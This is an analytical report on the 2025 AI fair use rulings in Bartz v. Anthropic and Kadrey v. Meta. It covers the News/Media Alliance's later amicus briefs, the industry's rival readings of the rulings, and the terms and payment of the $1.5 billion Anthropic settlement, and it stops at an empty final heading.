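# The News/Media Alliance's response to the 2025 AI fair use rulings in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

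## What the two judges decided and what they left open for news

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted books without permission. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on June 23, and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on June 25. Both held that the training in their cases was fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Their reasoning differed, and Chhabria spent much of his opinion explaining why companies in Meta's position would usually lose.

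The News/Media Alliance, the main trade association of US news and magazine publishers, was not a party to either case. It added magazine publishers in May 2022, when members of both groups approved a merger with MPA – The Association of Magazine Media, as Poynter (2022) reported. Danielle Coffey, previously the Alliance's general counsel, became chief executive on June 1, 2023, according to the Alliance's announcement. Her official biography, the News/Media Alliance's *Danielle Coffey*, lists the membership as 2,000 outlets. Coffey (2024), in *Statement of Danielle Coffey*, told a Senate subcommittee that it was over 2,200, from the largest publishers to hyperlocal newspapers. Rulings about books matter to these members because the same section of the Copyright Act covers novels and news articles. More than a dozen news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, as Editor and Publisher's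 *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI* reports. Their suits concern both training and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an AI product fetches current web pages and bases its answers to users' questions on them.

That section of the Act, Section 107, gives judges four factors to weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the copying. Commercial copying is harder to excuse. The main question is whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original.
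2. The nature of the original work. A novel gets stronger protection than computer code or a plain factual account.
3. How much the copier took, judged against what the purpose reasonably required.
4. Market harm, meaning the effect of the copying on the actual or potential market for the original.

No formula combines the four fair use factors. The copier has the burden of proof because fair use is a defence. In both cases, the argument was about purpose and market harm. The nature of the books favoured the authors and the amount copied for training favoured the AI company, but neither factor had much effect on the outcome.

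### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge Alsup's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), describes two ways the company got its books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million copies from shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books and papers. From 2024 it bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put both sets into a central library that it meant to keep forever. Engineers made training sets from the library, but many of the books never went into one.

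Anthropic wanted the judge to treat all of this as a single use, training. Alsup split it up, and the split decided the case.

Anthropic won on training. Alsup called the use "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who absorbs the classics and then writes something new. For the purposes of the ruling, he accepted the authors' contention that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. This did not change the outcome, because software filtered the models' output before it reached users, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had got through. He wrote that they would have a different case if it had, and that they remained free to bring one.

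Anthropic also won on the scanning, though on narrower grounds than it had argued. Each digital file replaced a paper copy that the company had bought and then destroyed, so the number of copies did not grow, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared any of the files outside the company. Alsup ruled that this change of format, which saved space and made the books searchable, was fair use whether or not Anthropic then trained on the files.

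Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library, however, finding that every fair use factor weighed against the company. Anthropic could have bought these books but paid nothing for them, and it kept them even after deciding never to train on them again. Alsup held that the pirated copies displaced sales "copy for copy". He ordered a trial on those copies and the resulting damages, adding that buying a book later would not undo the theft but might affect the amount. The parties reached a class settlement instead of going to trial.

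### Kadrey v. Meta

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* were the comedian Sarah Silverman and twelve other authors, most of them famous novelists. Meta first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). But publishers generally did not hold the rights to license books for AI training, and some never answered. After the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta instead trained its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Its downloads included at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

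Chhabria set out three ways training might harm the market for a book. The model might reproduce the book, but neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's work. Unpaid training might deprive the author of a licence fee, but Chhabria rejected this theory as a matter of law. Or the model might flood the market with competing works that don't copy the original. He thought plaintiffs would often win on this last theory, market dilution.

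The plaintiffs barely raised market dilution, which appeared in neither their complaint nor their own motion. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they referred in passing to an expert's few pages on AI-written books appearing on Amazon. Chhabria listed what was missing, including evidence of whether Llama can write such books, whether they compete with Silverman's memoir or another plaintiff's study of domestic violence, how many sales they take, and how much of the threat would remain if developers could not train on copyrighted books. Meta had an expert who found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. The plaintiffs had only speculation to set against that evidence, so Meta won on market harm and therefore won the case.

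Chhabria was unusually careful to limit Meta's win. Because the case was not a class action, the ruling affects only the rights of the thirteen plaintiffs. He wrote that it did not mean Meta's training was lawful, only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and failed to build a record for the right one. A second order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, which decided a related claim, ties the finding of fair use to the evidence presented at summary judgment. The one surviving claim was that Meta also uploaded pirated books to other users while downloading through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, published by the news site TorrentFreak, reported that this claim was still the last live part of the case in September 2026.

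### Where the judges agree and disagree

Both judges found training highly transformative, but for different reasons. Chhabria rejected the comparison to a human reader, because a person does not read a book by guessing a missing word, checking the answer and repeating the exercise billions of times. He found the use transformative because it produced a general tool that can edit an email or write code, whereas a book exists for entertainment or education. He added in a footnote that training a model designed to produce competitors to the works it learned from could be less transformative. Alsup made a similar point about *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a Delaware case in which a start-up had used material from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival search tool. He distinguished the case partly because Ross's tool did the same job as the original. An AI product built to do a newspaper's job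 would therefore be harder to defend under either order than a general-purpose model.

The judges disagreed directly about market dilution. Alsup assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing works but held that this did not count against fair use. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors against competition. Two days later, Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because, unlike teaching schoolchildren, a language model lets one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He also said that the precedent behind Alsup's view, *Sega v. Accolade*, was different. In that case, a games company copied a console maker's code to make compatible games. Chhabria noted that the company used only the functional parts of the code, whereas a language model writes better because it has learned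 from the authors' expression.

The judges disagreed about the law, so better evidence could not have settled the matter. Sales figures would not have helped the Bartz plaintiffs before Alsup, but they might have got the Kadrey plaintiffs to a jury. Chhabria has the stronger argument about schoolchildren, because the fourth factor requires a judge to ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, a test designed to account for scale. But he conceded that dilution had not mattered much in earlier copyright cases, and his ruling did not depend on it.

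Both judges rejected the theory that lost licensing fees count as market harm, and they did so on legal grounds, not for lack of evidence. Alsup found that the record could support either side on whether a market for training licences would develop. He assumed that it would, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to that market. Chhabria gave a fuller reason, that the theory is circular. Every plaintiff in a fair use case has lost the fee that the defendant would have paid for the disputed use. If that loss counted as market harm, the copyright owner would always win the fourth factor. He therefore considered it irrelevant whether a licensing market exists.

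Chhabria excluded fees for licensing a work "for a transformative purpose". Alsup accepted that lost fees had counted in earlier cases where the copier used a right that the law reserves to the owner, such as *Fox News v. TVEyes*, about a service that let clients search and watch recorded broadcasts. A publisher can therefore still count lost fees if it first shows that the use is not transformative, which matters a good deal to those that already sell licences. Chhabria also expected licensing to follow if AI companies lost on fair use. He wrote that if the works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them.

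Alsup treated building a pirated library as a separate, infringing use. He also doubted that any copier could justify downloading from a pirate site what it could have bought, even for immediate use in training, though he did not rest the decision on that. Chhabria explicitly disagreed, reasoning that downloading had to be judged by its ultimate purpose and was transformative because that purpose was training. He said piracy would still matter if it had helped the shadow libraries, for instance by bringing them advertising revenue, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of this. The disagreement comes partly from the facts, since Anthropic kept books it had decided never to train on, and Chhabria saw no proof that Meta had done the same.

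### How far the rulings reach

Both judges ruled on summary judgment, not on motions to dismiss, as some commentary says. A judge may grant summary judgment on the evidence gathered before trial if no factual dispute needs a jury, whereas a motion to dismiss tests only the complaint and takes its allegations as true. Anthropic had planned a motion to dismiss but dropped it. The distinction matters most for Kadrey, because the plaintiffs had already been through discovery on their own claims and still had no evidence of dilution.

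A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, as Chhabria's treatment of Alsup's ruling shows. Only an appeals court could settle the matter for California. In June 2026 the Kadrey plaintiffs asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They argued that courts had already given different answers to a new question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

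On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the decision against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described an "ordinary copyright case" in which a newcomer copied to become a direct competitor. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the ruling a disservice to fair use. The ruling does not bind judges in California or New York, and Ross's product was a search tool, not a model that generates text.

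### News in the Kadrey order

No news publisher took part in Kadrey, but Chhabria discussed the press several times. In one of his opening examples, a model trained on magazine articles could produce similar articles, perhaps for free, and substantially shrink the market for the originals. In the remark most useful to publishers, he later wrote that if a model could correctly report the news of the day, it might be expected to do great harm to "the print news market". Near the end, he added that news articles may be even more vulnerable than books to this indirect competition.

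Chhabria's remark about print news is one of several examples, along with images and gardening guides, of how dilution would vary from one kind of work to another. He explained that people choose a news article because it tells them clearly, accurately and concisely what happened, whereas they choose a novel for its style, characters or plot. A machine can therefore replace the article more easily, and readers may care less who wrote it. He added in a footnote that news does not deserve less protection for this reason, because copyright still covers a writer's choices about how to express facts.

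Readers want facts from news, which weakens publishers' copyright because nobody owns facts. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that news plaintiffs must prove either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human-made journalism.

Anyone who takes the second course will have to answer a question that the Kadrey plaintiffs could not: how much of the harm comes from training on the plaintiff's work? This is awkward for news because a model trained on last year's articles has no information about this morning's events. To report them, the product has to fetch the story, typically through RAG, and neither judge ruled on RAG. The harm that Chhabria imagined for print news may therefore come largely from a kind of copying that was not before him.

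Alsup's order offers publishers much less. He assumed that competing works would appear, including "alternative summaries of factual events", and dismissed them all. A newspaper that complained to him only of rival summaries would probably have lost, but if it could show its own sentences in a chatbot's answers, it would have had a different case, which he said the book authors had not brought.

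## How the Alliance read the rulings, and how the AI industry reads them

The Alliance had already argued in a 2023 white paper that copying expressive works to train and run generative AI is infringement and not fair use. In May 2025, about six weeks before the rulings, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication report on the same question, and the Alliance commended it.

The report gave publishers much of what they wanted. The Office found that training often threatens the market for the originals, and that the fourth factor will weigh against fair use where a licence is available or feasible. It considered RAG less likely to be transformative when the product summarises news articles instead of linking to them. But it did not decide whether training in general is transformative, because one model can serve both transformative and other purposes. Coffey would have preferred "a stronger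 conclusion on training of news media content". The Alliance still agreed with the Office that it was too early for the government to intervene in licensing markets, but MediaPost's *The AI Copyright Dodge* suggested that the Office may have made a mistake in not recommending legislation.

In June both judges rejected the publishers' position on the question the Copyright Office had left open, and both rejected the licensing argument the Office had accepted. The Alliance published no known statement on either ruling that June or July. Its first known comment on either case was its response to the Anthropic settlement.

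### The brief in Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Alliance set out its reading of the rulings on November 26, 2025, in an amicus brief in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, then on appeal in the Third Circuit. An amicus brief is a filing by a non-party to help the court decide a case.

Stephanos Bibas, the trial judge, had ruled against Ross on February 11, 2025, four months before the San Francisco decisions. Ross had copied more than 2,000 Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions, to build its search tool. The tool was not generative. It answered legal questions by returning existing opinions, much as Westlaw does, and Bibas found that Ross "meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a market substitute". He held that the copying was not transformative. He also found that it affected a potential market for headnotes as AI training data, which was enough to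 defeat Ross's claim of no harm whether or not Thomson Reuters had chosen to sell such data.

The Alliance supported Thomson Reuters, so it had to explain why the June rulings did not help Ross. The News/Media Alliance (2025) argued that Ross had copied in order to compete directly with Westlaw, whereas Anthropic and Meta had trained generative models. It added that the book authors had put no evidence in the record that the copying was intended to produce competing output or had done so.

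The point about direct competition is sound, and Alsup distinguished the Ross ruling partly on that ground. The point about the record fits *Kadrey* much better than *Bartz*, because Alsup held there that competing works do not count at all.

The Alliance also cited Chhabria in support of its own position, quoting his view that a highly transformative use can still fail to qualify as fair use if it does too much damage to the market for the original. It then quoted his remark about the print news market, introducing it with "to state the obvious". But the Alliance explained elsewhere in the brief that a model cannot report current events without RAG, so the remark is weaker support for an argument about training than the Alliance suggested.

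### The joint briefs in Concord and Mosaic

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics that Anthropic used to train its model, Claude. On March 30, 2026, the Alliance joined the Association of American Publishers' brief in the case, *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026). STM is an international association of academic publishers.

The four groups argued mainly from market harm. They said Anthropic loses on the fourth factor even if its copying is transformative, which they disputed. They relied on studies of memorisation, including one in which Stanford and Yale researchers extracted the text of books from commercial models. They wrote that storing copies in a model and then generating similar text is "just more copying". The *Kadrey* plaintiffs had no such evidence. Such evidence would have made less difference in *Bartz*, where Alsup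 ruled for Anthropic on training despite accepting that the models had memorised the books.

The groups called *Bartz* and *Kadrey* distinguishable but added in a footnote that the fair use analysis in both "was flawed". In the main text they quoted passages that supported their position. They cited Alsup's statement that downloading pirated books is infringement even if the copier immediately trains on them and then discards them, but didn't mention that he had not based his decision on it. They also quoted Chhabria's doubt that a company could fairly use books to build a hugely profitable tool that enables an endless stream of competitors, and this time acknowledged that the thin record had kept him from deciding the point.

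*In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* is a suit by authors against Mosaic, an AI developer, and its owner Databricks. On August 27, 2026, the Alliance joined the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), again with STM but without the Authors Guild. The attached brief first argues that copying for AI training is not transformative, which contradicts both June rulings. The publishers called the rulings "not controlling" and said that when the judges decided whether training was transformative, neither considered models' ability to generate substitutes.

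The rulings are not binding, but the complaint about substitutes is only partly fair. Chhabria considered competing output at length, though mostly under the fourth factor. His footnote about models designed to produce competing works seems to fit one of Mosaic's models, StoryWriter, which its developers designed to "read and write fictional stories". The publishers relied on StoryWriter but asked for a much broader rule, when they could have argued that Mosaic fell within Chhabria's exception.

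The Alliance had denied since 2023 that training is fair use, and its position did not change between November and August. It did become more open about rejecting the June rulings, mostly because the cases were different. In *Ross* it was defending a win over a company whose product was not generative, so it could set *Bartz* and *Kadrey* aside without calling them wrong. In *Concord* and *Mosaic* the defendants had built generative models, and the two rulings were among their best authorities. The choice of lawyers may also have mattered. The Alliance's outside counsel in *Ross* also signed the *Concord* brief, but a lawyer at the Association of American Publishers signed the one in *Mosaic*.

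The newer argument is in slight tension with the older one. In *Ross*, the Alliance argued that the June rulings did not apply because Claude and Llama are generative. In *Mosaic*, it joined an argument that a model which learns from expression to produce more expression has "little transformative purpose". The two arguments are compatible, because the Alliance never conceded that the June rulings were right, but a defendant could still quote the November brief against the August one.

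### How the industry reads the same rulings

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) filed a brief for Anthropic in *Concord* on April 27 with two other groups, NetChoice and AI Progress (CCIA, 2026). The three groups also filed for the defendants in *Mosaic* on August 27, the same day the publishers filed for the plaintiffs (CCIA, 2026). In both cases they told the judge that two federal courts had "squarely addressed" whether training on copyrighted material is fair use and had concluded that it is.

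This is accurate about who won but omits the limits Chhabria put on Meta's victory. CCIA called his warnings about market dilution an "advisory opinion" in April and dicta, or remarks unnecessary to the outcome, in August. The Alliance instead relies on those warnings and blames the outcome on the plaintiffs' record. CCIA is right that the dilution passages were unnecessary to the result. But neither ruling is binding, so their influence on *Concord* and *Mosaic* depends on whether the judges in those cases find the reasoning persuasive.

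Within days of the rulings, the law firm Crowell & Moring took a more cautious view. Its *AI Companies Prevail in Path-Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) told clients that AI companies had plausible defences, but that whether they could always succeed depended on their circumstances and on further decisions by the courts and Congress.

### Whether training is transformative

The industry first argues that training serves a different purpose from the works it copies. CCIA said that a novel exists to entertain and a piece of reportage to inform, whereas a developer trains a model to extract statistical relationships among fragments of text. A developer that wanted to give users the same books on demand, it argued, could do so far more cheaply with a searchable database. CCIA likened training to other copying of whole works that courts had excused because it served a different purpose, including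 Google's scanning of books to make them searchable and its use of thumbnails in image search. It also pointed to uses of Mosaic's open models that a novel could not serve, such as analysing clinical trials and detecting fraud.

Publishers rely heavily on *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about an Andy Warhol portrait of the musician Prince, based on another artist's photograph. The Court held that licensing the portrait to a magazine was not transformative. CCIA reads the decision narrowly, arguing that the portrait and the photograph had the same use, illustrating a magazine story about Prince, while model parameters and a novel share no such use.

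The Association of American Publishers and its co-signers answered that the search cases involved tools that gave people information about a work or helped them find it. None of those tools learned from prose in order to write it. Copyright protects an author's choice and order of words, which the publishers believe is what a language model learns. They could quote Chhabria, who had written that Meta's models needed "high-quality expression". CCIA, replying to a similar argument from the plaintiffs, said that the patterns a model learns are facts about language, which nobody owns.

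Much of this depends on whether a judge looks at the training or at what the model writes afterwards. Training looks computational, but a story the model writes has the same purpose as any other story. Both judges who ruled in June viewed the model as a general tool, and CCIA has the better argument for a model that can also translate and write code. The publishers' argument is stronger for a narrow product like StoryWriter.

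The industry's fair use argument is weaker for news than its briefs suggest. If reportage exists to inform, as CCIA wrote, then an AI product that tells people what happened today has much the same purpose as a newspaper. CCIA would answer that the training had a different purpose, but that does not cover retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model draws on retrieved articles as it answers a user.

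### Whether market dilution counts as harm

The Copyright Office had warned of dilution before Chhabria did, finding in its May 2025 report that the speed and scale of AI output pose a serious risk to markets for works like those in the training data. In *Mosaic*, the Association of American Publishers and its co-signers added the kind of evidence that the Kadrey plaintiffs had lacked. They cited a 2026 working paper in which Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of e-books published each month had tripled since the release of ChatGPT, and an August 2026 study in which Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book had fallen most in the genres where AI text had spread furthest.

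These studies make dilution much more than speculation, but they don't answer all of Chhabria's questions. A fall in revenue across a genre cannot show how much of the threat comes from training on copyrighted books. The figures also concern books, so a news publisher would need figures of its own.

One of CCIA's objections is about causation. In *Concord*, CCIA imagined someone who wrote a children's book about a trip to the zoo. If AI helps people write other popular children's books, CCIA argued, that writer suffers whether or not the developer trained on the zoo book, so the harm cannot come from copying it.

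That does not fully support CCIA's conclusion. If models can flood the market because they were trained on copyrighted books, then the copying did cause the flood. It also hurt authors whose books no developer copied, although those authors have no claim. The objection is stronger against a plaintiff who sues over a handful of books, since the model would be about as good without them. The publishers respond by citing *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision about a rap parody. Under that decision, judges must consider the effect of unrestricted and widespread conduct of the same sort, so they can look beyond the few books in the suit.

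The two sides also disagree about *Sega v. Accolade*, the precedent behind Alsup's view. CCIA reads it as a general rule that copying does no relevant harm if it merely lets the copier enter the market for works of the same type. The News/Media Alliance had argued in *Ross*, much as Chhabria did, that the copying in *Sega* was functional. It added that the copying was necessary, whereas Ross could have trained its tool on public court opinions. CCIA replied that the principle applies even when the copied work is not computer code, and noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has ever adopted the dilution theory. CCIA described Chhabria's court as the first to propose that theory in April, and as the only one by August.

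The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in *Concord*, raised an objection that matters more for news. It argued that because copyright does not cover facts, ideas or styles, it does not recognise harm from sales lost to a rival that takes only these. The foundation relied on the Google Books case, in which the appeals court accepted that a short extract might cost the author a sale by giving a reader the one fact they needed, but held that this loss did not count.

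This weakens the Kadrey remark that the Alliance often quotes. Someone who drops a newspaper because a chatbot supplies the day's facts is in much the same position as that reader. Dilution may therefore be an unusually plausible economic harm for news publishers, but an unusually difficult one to argue in court. The Alliance answered in *Ross* that copyright still protects the wording of a news story, but that doesn't help a publisher when a chatbot restates its facts in different words.

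### Whether lost licensing fees count

In its *Ross* brief, the News/Media Alliance relied on Judge Bibas for its licensing argument, calling his recognition of a market for AI training data "not only correct but critical to publishers". The brief discussed the June rulings elsewhere but did not mention that both had rejected this theory.

The three decisions can plausibly be reconciled, because Bibas had found that Ross's copying was not transformative, and Chhabria excluded fees only for licensing a transformative use. On that reading, the Ross ruling helps a publisher with licensing only if the publisher first persuades the court that the use was not transformative. The publishers' claim in *Mosaic* that training is not transformative therefore matters a great deal to them. If that claim fails, they need a judge to reject what both Alsup and Chhabria held about licensing.

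In *Concord*, the Association of American Publishers and the other groups responded to those holdings by suggesting that the judges had given the market little attention because it was less developed at the time. They argued that refusing to recognise a market because it is new would be "equally circular". But neither judge gave newness as a reason. Alsup assumed that the market would develop, and Chhabria thought its existence irrelevant, so a longer list of deals does not answer either of them.

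The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Chhabria's point about circularity by citing *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 decision about software code. In that case, the Supreme Court gave the same warning about counting the "theoretical market" for licensing the disputed use. In *Mosaic*, the Association of American Publishers and its co-signers focused on the word "theoretical". They argued that this market is real because publishers already license their work to AI companies. They also argued that it meets the test in *Campbell*, which asks whether creators would in general develop a market or license others to do so, since many publishers are willing to license AI training, while few authors would license a parody of their own book.

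This is a better answer than the one in *Concord*, but it is still incomplete. Although the deals show that publishers will sell, they do not show that the buyers needed permission, because a company may pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get reliable access to new articles. The publishers' closest precedent is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, in which an appeals court counted lost fees for photocopying journal articles even though the licensing market was young. But people use a photocopied article for the same purpose as the original, to read it, so the case does not show that lost fees count when the purpose is different.

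*Fox News v. TVEyes* is more useful to publishers. As the Association of American Publishers and the other groups pointed out in *Concord*, the court found the clip service somewhat transformative but still ruled for Fox, because the service had taken over a function Fox could charge for. A publisher's lost fees may therefore count even when a use is partly transformative. But TVEyes let its clients watch Fox's own broadcasts. An AI product that fetches an article and passes on its contents resembles that service far more than a trained model does, so the precedent is likely to help publishers more with RAG than with training.

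The two sides also disagree about how licensing would affect competition. The publishers argued in both joint briefs that it would help smaller developers by giving them lawful access to good data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation expects licensing to shut smaller developers out. It cited research that at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects pages from across the web. The collection holds more than 9.5 petabytes, and finding and paying every owner would be virtually impossible. This is a serious objection to requiring licenses for training on the open web, but a weaker one for RAG, where the product fetches particular articles from publishers that the company can identify.

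## The Anthropic settlement and what Coffey said it showed

The June 2025 ruling in *Bartz* left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. Only three authors were suing, over a handful of books, so losing would have cost the company little. A month later the claim had grown large enough to threaten its finances, and by the end of August Anthropic had agreed to settle.

### From three authors to a class

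In July, Alsup allowed the suit to go ahead as a class action, as Publishers Weekly's *Opening Shots* (2025) recounts. The three authors could now sue on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to qualifying books that Anthropic had downloaded from two shadow libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi).

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, to review the class certification order immediately. MediaPost's *Silicon Valley, Digital Rights Groups Back Anthropic In Battle With Authors* reported that the company called the case possibly the largest copyright class action ever, with up to seven million potential claimants and damages that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025) reported that Anthropic also complained of "inordinate pressure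 on Anthropic to settle notwithstanding the merits".

NetChoice (2025), whose members include Google and Meta, told the Ninth Circuit that a class seeking "potentially ruinous statutory damages" would force settlements, and that these would influence fair use for the whole industry before the courts had properly considered the constitutional questions. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, raised a similar objection on behalf of authors. They feared that Anthropic would have to settle, leaving important questions about authors' rights and AI without an adequate answer. But few authors could afford to sue an AI company over a single book, and a class action is the usual remedy for that.

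Alsup refused to delay the trial, and the Ninth Circuit had not yet decided whether to review the class order when the two sides reached a deal.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The threat came from statutory damages. A copyright owner who registered the work in time can seek an amount within a range set by law, without proving actual loss. The minimum is usually $750 per work, or $200 if the infringer was innocent. For wilful infringement, the court has discretion to raise the award to as much as $150,000 per work, according to the statute quoted in Banner Witcoff's *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History*.

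The final list of covered books has 482,460 works, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Multiplying gives the range of possible outcomes if Anthropic had lost at trial, with the settlement for comparison:

| Basis | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
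| Usual minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees and interest | about $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum, wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic's warning of hundreds of billions of dollars was therefore too high for the list the parties eventually agreed on. But $72.4 billion was about 40% of the company's recent $183 billion valuation.

An award of the maximum statutory damages for every book was unlikely. The authors would have had to prove wilfulness, and according to the approval order, courts have questioned whether enormous statutory awards to large classes are constitutional. But the settlement cost about 2% of the maximum, so a one-in-fifty chance of that verdict was enough to justify paying, even if Anthropic expected to owe nothing otherwise. The payment is therefore poor evidence of how Anthropic rated its chances on fair use.

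### The terms

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest and gets none of it back if rightsholders fail to claim. The settlement papers usually give a rounded figure of $3,000 per work.

A book had to meet several conditions to qualify:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from LibGen or PiLiMi.
- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, the numbers that publishers and Amazon use to identify books.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.
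- It appeared on the agreed list of works.

These conditions explain much of the gap between the seven million pirated copies and the 482,460 works. The registration rule also ensured that every book in the class was eligible for statutory damages.

The settlement did not cover news articles, because the class definition is limited to books with an ISBN or ASIN, and ordinary articles have neither. A news company could have collected money only if it owned the rights to a listed book. News publishers also gave up no claims over their articles, because the settlement does not affect claims over unlisted works.

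Owners of listed books released their claims over Anthropic's copying up to August 25, 2025, including copying for training. They kept any claims over its models' output, past or future, and over anything the company does after that date. The authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser wrote in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the deal "does not give Anthropic a license or permission for future AI training".

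Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from the two libraries and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It stated in the agreement that it had not used either library to train any model it released commercially.

### Approval and payment

In early September 2025, Alsup declined to approve the deal because he considered it incomplete. He gave preliminary approval on September 25 and called the settlement "fair", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025).

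Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, later took over the case. Ars Technica's *Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement is getting messy as judge delays approval* (2026) reported that she put off her decision at a hearing in May 2026 so that she could hear more about the objections, including complaints that the payments were a "pittance". She granted final approval on July 20. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) called the settlement the largest known in a US copyright case.

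Class members and others filed 54 objections or comments, and Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection. She told those who thought $1.5 billion was too little that the authors might have lost at trial and received nothing, or won and then spent years on appeals. Most rightsholders seem to have agreed with her. By April they had claimed 91% of the listed works, and valid and timely opt-outs covered only 1,802. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) noted that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. Those people remain free to sue.

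The lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and later for $187.5 million, but Martínez-Olguín awarded about $101.6 million. Law firms that she had left out of the award filed the only two notices of appeal, which did not delay payment to authors because they concern only fees.

By September 2026 Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion plus interest toward the settlement, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026). After fees and costs, that allowed a first payment of about $2,203.56 for each of 449,731 claimed works, to be shared by each book's authors and publishers. According to the official settlement website, payments would start in the week of November 23, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported on November 28 that they were reaching authors. Owners who still disagree about how to split a work's payment will have to wait for it.

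The last $450 million should add roughly $930 per work before interest. Anthropic must pay it by September 25, 2027, or within 30 days of a qualifying funding event if that comes sooner. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed its initial public offering. Entangled Text, a company that sells writing software, reported in a news item, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), that the offering triggers the final payment. If that is right, the money is due by about December 20, 2026.

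### Coffey's statement

Anthropic announced the deal on August 26, 2025, according to Law360's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic, PBC*, and the News/Media Alliance issued Coffey's statement the same day, before the terms were public. Alsup's *Order re Settlement in Principle* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gave the parties until noon on September 5 to file for approval, and the details came out that day.

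Coffey said the settlement reflected "a growing recognition" that AI companies must compensate creators for using their works. She said Big Tech needed to work with creators "in a sustainable way" because it needs their work. She also called for clear rules on use and compensation, so that publishers, journalists and authors could keep producing work that consumers and AI companies value.

The statement does not mention piracy or fair use. In its introduction to the statement, the Alliance says the authors accused Anthropic of infringing their copyrights by using their work in training. The case had started with that claim, but the authors had lost that part of it in June.

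The Copyright Alliance (2025), a separate group that represents copyright owners across many industries, responded on September 8, once the terms were public. Its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, called the deal a victory for all owners "whose works are pirated and then used by AI companies". He predicted similar outcomes for other developers that had used shadow libraries. He ended with the broader claim that the settlement proved AI companies could afford to pay for works and still innovate.

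Kupferschmid's account is closer to what happened. Even his broader point, that AI companies can afford to pay for training material, is more modest than Coffey's claim that they must. A large payment is some evidence that they can afford it, but not that they have a duty to pay, and paying once for fewer than half a million books does not show that a company could pay for everything it trains on.

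Coffey gave no figures because she did not have the terms when she spoke. She also left out piracy, although Alsup's June ruling and July class order were already public and together made it clear that the coming trial was about pirated copies.

### Whether the settlement supports her reading

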